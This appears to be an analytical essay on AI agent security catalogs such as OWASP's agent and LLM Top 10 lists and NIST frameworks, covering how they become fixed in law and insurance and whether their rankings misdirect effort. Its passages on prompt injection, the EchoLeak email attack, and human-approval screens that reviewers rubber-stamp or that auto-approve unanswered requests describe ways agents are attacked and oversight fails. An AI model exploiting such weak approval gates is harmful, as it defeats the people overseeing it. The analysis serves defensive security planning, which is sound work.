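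The Record also describes a 2015 act that protects companies that share information about hacking threats with the government. The act briefly expired in 2025, and Congress then extended it temporarily. Senator Rand Paul has vowed to block its renewal unless Congress also bars CISA from work against online disinformation, which has no direct connection to the act. Putting CVE into law could protect it from a contract error but similarly expose it to disputes unrelated to software flaws.

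### Standards and insurance for agents

Few binding documents appear to name the agent lists yet, but companies are building things that depend on them. The insurance startup AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents. In March 2026, OWASP released a crosswalk between AIUC-1 and AIVSS to help companies with risk assessment and compliance.

AIVSS depends on CVSS 4.0, so a new version of CVSS would force OWASP to revise its scoring method or stay on an old version. OWASP calls AIVSS a "living framework" and expects to update its list of core risks. But its report format accepts only ten risks, so anyone who had built software around the format would have to change that software if OWASP added an eleventh. AIUC says it updates its standard every quarter. A crosswalk between two changing documents is correct only for the versions that were compared.

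Insurers could make the lists more influential. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and wrote that insurers and underwriters refer to the OWASP and MITRE catalogs. They also cite research that describes insurers as unofficial regulators, because their underwriting standards turn disputed risks into conditions that customers have to meet. If an insurer asked every applicant about each ASI entry, companies that never chose to follow the list would have to address it.

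Insurers publicly describe their AI coverage in broad terms such as "hallucination" or "AI Model Error," and one widely available exclusion applies to harm "arising out of generative artificial intelligence." None of these phrases depends on what OWASP puts in its third entry. Because Leung and colleagues relied on public statements, their study can't show how often contracts refer to a catalog.

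Insurance may also be easier to update than other contracts because commercial policies commonly last a year. After the 2017 NotPetya attack showed that many policies did not specify whether they covered cyber losses, Lloyd's required property reinsurance contracts to do so by 2020. A similar requirement could lead insurers to replace outdated wording about agents. Changes may take longer in the United States, where insurers file some policy forms state by state.

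### Laws that name a framework

A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, gives companies a reason to follow NIST. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognized framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defense and named the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed that act in 2025, before it took effect.

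Both laws refer to the latest version of NIST's framework, so legislators don't have to act each time NIST revises it. This also lets a federal agency change what counts as a defense under state law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, for reasons largely unrelated to managing risks in Texas.

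The Texas law identifies NIST's profile by its title, which includes the words "Artificial Intelligence." If NIST renames the profile to match the government's new term, "super intelligence," a court might have to decide whether the renamed document is the profile's most recent version. The court would probably say yes, and the damage is limited because the law also allows other frameworks, but companies would have to pay lawyers to settle the question.

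These laws also refer to guidance on managing AI in general. In the Eticas comparison of 18 frameworks, NIST's framework matched agent risks only weakly. A company could therefore follow the latest version and still neglect dangers particular to agents, so the legal standard would lag behind the technology even if everyone used the current edition.

The European Union's approach is more likely to keep particular editions in use. Under its AI Act, a company that follows a harmonized standard can be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the EU has cited a dated edition of the standard in its Official Journal. European standards bodies write these standards, so the ASI Top 10 could get this status only if one of them adopted its content, which would then change on that body's schedule instead of OWASP's.

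### Does frequent revision help?

The publishers have revised their lists quickly so far. OWASP has issued three editions of its list for language models in about three years. NIST's taxonomy is approaching its third edition, with a new series number and new terms. Users' dependence on an old edition has not stopped either publisher from changing the next one.

But frequent revision makes an edition go out of date sooner. Suppose a company signs a three-year contract at a random time, and the contract requires the newest edition on that day.

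| Time between editions | Average time the contract spends on a replaced edition | Average age of the edition over the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 16 of 36 months | 38 months |
| 20 months | 26 of 36 months | 28 months |
| 10 months | 31 of 36 months | 23 months |

With a new edition every 20 months, the company waits an average of 10 months for the next one, then spends the remaining 26 months of the contract on a replaced edition. The edition is also 10 months old on average when the company signs, so its average age over the contract is 28 months. Faster revision therefore leaves more users on replaced editions, but those editions are newer. However often the publisher revises, the average age can't fall below 18 months, which is half the length of the contract. Shorter contracts would help more than faster revision.

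An old edition of an agent list can miss a lot. OWASP published the ASI Top 10 in December 2025, and by April 2026 it had a separate project for the risks of skills that agents load. Leung and colleagues call that project the most volatile part of their threat catalog. The older list still covers some of these risks because its supply chain entry is broad enough to include a malicious skill. Broad entries stay relevant longer but give engineers less guidance on what to test.

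The study also shows how fast references can go out of date. Its second version, dated 12 June 2026, labels threats with OWASP's numbers. OWASP replaced its language model list 12 weeks later and changed the meaning of most of its numbers. An undated reference could therefore keep its wording while the duty it refers to changed, which would confuse people in a different way than an outdated list would.

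OWASP and MITRE will most likely keep changing their catalogs over the next few years, because few binding rules depend on them. Some contracts, regulations and certificates will most likely stay several editions behind. A list could freeze if a large buyer or regulator adopted it and thousands of companies built their compliance work around it, as happened with the payment card pass mark.

### Signs that a list has stuck

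The use of an old edition is evidence that a list has become hard to change only if the edition misses something important and people keep it because of contracts, tools or laws. Some companies may simply prefer the old edition.

| Where to look | Evidence of ossification | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The second edition of the ASI Top 10 | Two years later, most contracts and testing tools still use the first | Testers and auditors switch within a year |
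| AIVSS | FIRST replaces CVSS 4.0, but OWASP keeps requiring it so that old scores stay comparable | OWASP updates the method and companies rescore their agents |
| Insurance | Policies quote ASI numbers and keep them after OWASP changes their meaning | Insurers revise their questions at the next renewal |
| Laws | A regulation fixes an edition of a list and the agency leaves it there after NIST or OWASP adds major agent attacks | Agencies amend the reference promptly, or courts expect companies to consider newer guidance |
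| The publishers | OWASP or NIST rejects a correction because too many users would have to adapt | They split, drop or rename entries despite complaints |

Evidence about the publishers will be the hardest to find, because they seldom announce the changes they reject. Public comments on NIST's drafts may offer an early clue. If companies stop arguing that an entry is wrong and start arguing that changing it would cost too much, the list is becoming fixed.

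## Will the agent lists draw effort to the wrong risks?

The hospital with the booking agent could insist on the newest edition of every list and still spend its money badly. A list might rank risks in the wrong order. If it puts malicious emails first, staff may work on them all year while the agent keeps sending patients to the wrong clinic. A list might also cover only attacks, leaving no one responsible for wrong bookings. Or the hospital might satisfy the list instead of reducing harm, for example if its insurer wants a completed checklist and the engineers spend their time filling it in.

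OWASP published no data behind the ASI Top 10, but its LLM list gives a better idea of how closely experts' judgment matches events. For the 2026 edition, published on 3 August, OWASP compared the experts' ranking with recorded incidents for the first time (OWASP, 2026).

### What experts feared and what went wrong

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project drew its 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, found enough detail in 6,639 of them. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

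| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Text that the model reads changes what it does |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals private data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The application has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A component from outside is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model |
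| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Someone can run up huge computing costs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong answer looks credible enough for people or programs to act on it |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | Users extract instructions or other material meant only for the model |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Attackers exploit the store of text that the application searches |
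| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Invicti reports that the practitioner vote and the incident data matched on Sensitive Information Disclosure, and that both supported the rise of Excessive Agency. They differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data.

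The project leaders gave the vote most of the weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. That is a cautious way to use a first set of data, but it means the order depended heavily on the weights. The next table shows this with invented scores out of 100.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Score if the vote counts for three-quarters | Score if the vote counts for half |
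|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.8 | 52.5 |
| Excessive agency | 65 | 80 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45.0 | 60.0 |

The three risks stay in the order the voters chose when the vote counts for three-quarters, but prompt injection falls from first to last when it counts for half.

### The defense effect

OWASP says the number of prompt injections is low because companies work hard to prevent them, so few successful attacks reach a public database. It calls this the defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's conclusion that "the public count understates the risk."

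The effect is real in other fields. Measles is rare where most children are vaccinated, and no doctor concludes from this that vaccination can stop. But doctors also know that outbreaks follow when vaccination rates fall. The incident count gives OWASP no comparable evidence, because a low count has several possible causes:

Recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that reach a public database × share that the classifier files under prompt injection

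Suppose attackers make a million attempts and one in a thousand succeeds, which gives 1,000 successful attacks. If companies notice a fifth of them, a tenth of those reach a database, and the classifier files half of these under prompt injection, the database lists ten prompt injection attacks. It would also list ten if attackers made only 50,000 attempts against weaker defenses that let one in 50 through. The defense effect concerns only the second factor in the formula, the share of attempts that succeed.

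The other factors could easily be small. CVE's rules exclude most wordings that merely get past a filter, as well as flaws in agents that companies build for their own staff. The classifier could also lower the total for prompt injection, which is often only the first step in an attack that ends in a data leak or an unauthorized payment. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, fits three entries on the LLM list. If the classifiers gave each incident a single label, a case like that could count only as Sensitive Information Disclosure.

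The history of SQL injection also casts doubt on OWASP's explanation. Programmers have long had a reliable defense against SQL injection, yet vulnerability databases hold tens of thousands of records of it. A flaw tends to be recorded more often when many people look for it, so security teams' attention to prompt injection should have raised its count.

People who work on the problem also doubt that defenses are that good. Steve Wilson of the LLM project told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026).

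OWASP could answer that even if attackers often fool the model, no incident follows when the defenses around it keep it from reaching anything valuable. That is possible, but if most companies limited their models this well, Excessive Agency should also be rare in the record, and it is one of the entries that moved up the list because of the incidents.

So the defense effect probably explains some of the gap, but incomplete records and the way incidents are sorted explain it at least as well. If defenses are keeping the count low, a company should keep paying for them. But if the databases miss most prompt injections, the count can't show whether the defenses work.

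### Could any data refute the explanation?

No incident count could contradict OWASP's view that prompt injection is a serious risk, because OWASP would read a low count as a sign that companies are preventing attacks. OWASP did not make the same allowance for other entries. Companies have also long worked to prevent data leaks, for instance, yet leaks still rank high in the incident record.

Other kinds of data could test the explanation, because it makes predictions:

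- Agents with few defenses should suffer many more successful injections than well-defended agents that attackers target equally often.
- Logs should show large numbers of failed attempts at well-defended companies.
- If testers switch off one defense at a time on a copy of a real system, the success rate should rise sharply.
- Incidents with confirmed harm should include a smaller share of prompt injections than incidents without it.

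The last comparison may soon be possible. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the Orca AI Incident Archive, an open database of security incidents involving agents. The archive holds 354 records from December 2024 to 22 September 2026, 127 of them with confirmed damage. The records include indirect prompt injection and misuse of passwords and other credentials.

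### Counting what a database misses

Comparing two databases can give an estimate of how much they miss, which can't be learned from either one alone. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one archive holds 40 prompt injection incidents, and OWASP's collection includes 10 of them. Then OWASP's collection probably contains about a quarter of all prompt injection incidents, so if it holds 200, the true number would be around 800. If a similar comparison showed that the collection contains half of all misinformation incidents, the prompt injection count would need multiplying by four and the misinformation count by two, which could change their order.

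The method assumes that the two sources find incidents independently, but public archives draw on many of the same news reports and researchers' announcements. An incident in one is therefore more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimate too low. Neither archive would contain an attack that a company kept secret, so researchers would also need private sources such as insurance claims or companies' own logs.

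People have made similar mistakes with older vulnerability counts. In January 2015 a news article reported that SQL injection flaws had surged to a three-year high, based on a company's analysis of NVD data. Jericho (2015) objected in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* that NVD's data comes from CVE, which does not promise to cover every published flaw.

The EU's new duty to report exploited flaws will fill only part of the gap. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that the law governs products, not how companies deploy agents. If a company gives a sound product far too many permissions and loses its files, the manufacturer may have no flaw to report.

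### Who should put prompt injection first?

A list can rank risks by how much harm they would do if everyone dropped their defenses, or by how much harm the next hour of work would prevent. Even if the defense effect is entirely real, OWASP's argument supports putting prompt injection at the top only by the first measure. A company that uses the list to plan new spending needs the second.

For example, a bank may have spent two years protecting its agents from malicious text, so that more filters would stop only a few more attacks. It might prevent more harm by checking whether its agents' answers are right before other programs act on them. A small firm that has just connected an unprotected agent to its email should probably deal with prompt injection first, so the same ranking helps the firm but misdirects the bank.

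The remedy a company chooses matters at least as much as the order. A filter that looks for malicious text gives no protection from an agent that is wrong. Limiting what the agent can do reduces the damage whether it obeys a stranger's email or misreads a request. OWASP recommends such limits throughout all ten entries of the 2026 list.

A badly ordered list does less harm to a company that takes this advice, because much of the work on the first item also helps with the third and the seventh. A company that reads only the entry names may spend its budget on filters.

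### Threats across sixteen frameworks

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together, to look for gaps in the frameworks' scope. Their study, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, came from a small organization called Crew Scaler and was one of the responses to NIST's request for advice on securing agents.

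They began with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. A generative AI model searched it for threats and produced about 1,700 candidates, which an expert with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems reviewed. The final 193 threats fall into nine categories, and the researchers used a three-point scale to score how well each framework covers each threat.

Of the 16 frameworks, OWASP's work on agents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3 percent, and best covered threats that arise during design. A toolkit from the Pentagon's AI office best covered threats that arise while developers build a system and while companies run it. Five threats were in none of the frameworks.

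The 65.3 percent makes OWASP's coverage look better than it is. The paper also says that no framework covers most of any single category, and that a framework should average at least 2 points. These statements are consistent with the 65.3 percent if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum. On that reading, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33 percent. OWASP's average would be 1.96 points, which is 48 percent of the way from no coverage to full coverage.

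Non-determinism was the worst-covered category, averaging 1.231 across the frameworks on a scale from 1 to 3. It concerns agents that plan differently each time they run, so passing a test gives little assurance about the next run. Data leakage was the second worst, at 1.340.

The low score for data leakage is surprising, since almost every security framework deals with private data. It may be a result of how the researchers chose the threats. They told the model to explain why each threat was different from those that NIST and others had already described for single AI models. This kept the list focused on what is new about groups of agents, but it also removed many threats that the older frameworks cover well, which probably lowered the scores of NIST's own documents the most.

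The study also counts every threat equally, whether it is common or has never happened. A framework could cover 180 rare threats, miss the 13 that cause most of the damage, and still get a high score. The study can identify topics that nobody has written about, such as non-determinism, but it can't show which framework would prevent the most harm.

### Failures with no attacker

An AI agent can do harm even when no one attacks it, for example by booking a hospital patient into the wrong clinic. ATLAS and NIST's 2025 taxonomy leave out such failures. OWASP's agent list covers only some of them and has no separate entry for an agent that makes a mistake. The closest of its ten entries are Cascading Failures (eighth) and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ninth).

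The vote on the LLM list suggests that this reflects a habit of mind among security specialists. Mend.io, another security company, argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners think first of risks that involve an attacker, which would explain why they put misinformation near the bottom. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. Wrong answers like this do more harm now that other programs act on them than they did when a person read them in a chat window.

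Mend.io says that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The incident record doesn't show this, because it counts incidents and not what they cost. A hundred reports of imaginary flaws might waste 300 hours of engineers' time, while a single flaw like EchoLeak could expose a company's most sensitive files. The CWE Top 25 formula has a similar weakness, since the number of flaws can outweigh their severity.

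Misinformation's high rank may also depend on which databases OWASP used. Vulnerability databases seldom include chatbots' wrong answers, so most of those cases probably came from the database of AI harms. Misinformation would have ranked higher if OWASP had drawn more records from that database, and might have almost disappeared if it had used only vulnerability databases. The data therefore give good reason to think that voters underrate failures without an attacker, but they don't show by how much.

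Other entries also contain such failures. Unbounded Consumption covers attackers who run up a company's bill, but Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can also exhaust a budget. Limiting how many steps an agent may take protects a company in both cases.

A longer list might not fix the problem of scope. These lists usually go to security teams, which may have no authority over whether an agent gives correct answers. At the hospital, the people who would notice wrong bookings work at the front desk. If they never see the list, an eleventh entry on wrong bookings would change little.

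### When following the list replaces the work

Many lists of safeguards include human approval, which is easy to put on a checklist. Nguyen and colleagues describe how it can fail. A person gets a request to approve each tool call, and a workflow with five agents can turn one task into five requests. A team that handles 200 such tasks a day gets 1,000 requests, which take more than five and a half hours at 20 seconds each. Reviewers therefore start to approve requests without reading them, but an auditor would still find a human approving every action.

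Approval screens can make this worse. A request labeled "Update customer record" may hide a direct change to a live database. If the system automatically approves requests that nobody answers in time, attackers can also send a dangerous one on a Friday evening.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, accepts OWASP's advice to limit the damage but fears that companies will respond by adding "another gate, another approval step." He told ReversingLabs that nobody can inspect an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent produces it afresh on each run. He prefers systems that notice a failure quickly, find its cause and adapt. He also objects to the high rank of Excessive Agency, because an agent with fewer powers is less able to find and repair its own security gaps.

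Maccherone is right that approving every step doesn't work, but fast feedback is not enough for actions that nobody can undo. Once an agent has sent passwords to a stranger, noticing it within a second doesn't bring them back. Companies need firm limits on a few irreversible actions and can rely more on feedback for the rest. A checklist that records only whether a company has human approval would not distinguish a company with such limits from one whose staff approve every request.

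### Do companies that follow the lists have fewer incidents?

OWASP says that people downloaded the 2026 LLM list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and that its AI security project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures show interest in the lists, but not how many companies changed anything after reading them or whether those companies had fewer incidents.

Older catalogs have had mixed effects. Organizations fix flaws on KEV faster than other flaws, so a list can change what people do. But SQL injection stayed on the CWE Top 25 for years after the way to prevent it was widely known. Each KEV entry concerns a particular flaw, usually with a patch, and an administrator can check whether the patch is in place. The agent lists lack these advantages, since an entry such as Agent Goal Hijack names a general risk that an administrator can't patch.

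Simply comparing companies that follow a list with those that don't would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to adopt lists and would probably have fewer incidents anyway. If the companies that follow a list also monitor their agents more closely, they would notice more incidents, which could make the list look harmful.

An insurer could run a better test by starting to require controls based on the ASI Top 10 when each customer renews its policy. Customers renew at different times of year, so for some months the insurer would have similar companies with and without the requirement, and it could compare their claims.

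If 4 percent of companies have a serious incident in a year and the controls halve that rate, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 companies in each group for a full year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The requirement would reach everyone within a year, so the insurer would have to delay it for some customers or include more companies. An insurer with only a few hundred customers that use agents could not do this alone.

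### The case for an imperfect list

A list misdirects effort only if people would have done better without it. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, says that when he began looking into agent security, OWASP's research was one of the only resources available. His company sponsors the project, but in 2025 few other people had tried to describe the whole problem. Without a list, many companies would have based their priorities on the first vendor to contact them or the latest attack in the news.

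An imperfect list can beat guesswork. A company that had time for only three of ten risks and picked them at random would, on average, choose 0.9 of the three worst. A list with two of the three worst in its top three would more than double that. Most security teams choose better than at random, though, and a company with good records of its own agents' failures should trust those above any general list.

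Shared priorities also help people who can't judge the risks themselves. A hospital's purchasing office may know nothing about prompt injection, but it can ask a vendor how its product handles each entry on the list. Even if the vendor answers poorly, it can no longer claim it was unaware of the problem.

These benefits depend on the list covering the main dangers and on people treating it as a place to start, and they depend little on the order of its entries. The agent lists are most likely to misdirect effort where an insurer or customer demands proof that each entry has been addressed but doesn't ask what has actually gone wrong.

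### Results that would change the forecast

The case that the lists misdirect effort would be stronger if companies' own records showed that their agents' mistakes cost them more than attacks did, while they spent most of their agent safety money on stopping attacks. It would also be stronger if attackers rarely targeted even badly protected agents, because defenses could not then explain the low count of attacks. Finally, it would be stronger if voters still ranked misinformation near the bottom of the next LLM list after it ranked near the top in another year of incidents.

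The opposite results would support the lists. If removing the usual defenses made successful prompt injections many times more common in tests, OWASP would have good evidence for its first-ranked entry. If voters' rankings moved closer to the incident record in the next edition, the voting would be correcting the list's order. And if insured companies that adopted the recommended limits on their agents made fewer claims than similar companies that had not yet done so, that would be direct evidence that following a list prevents harm.
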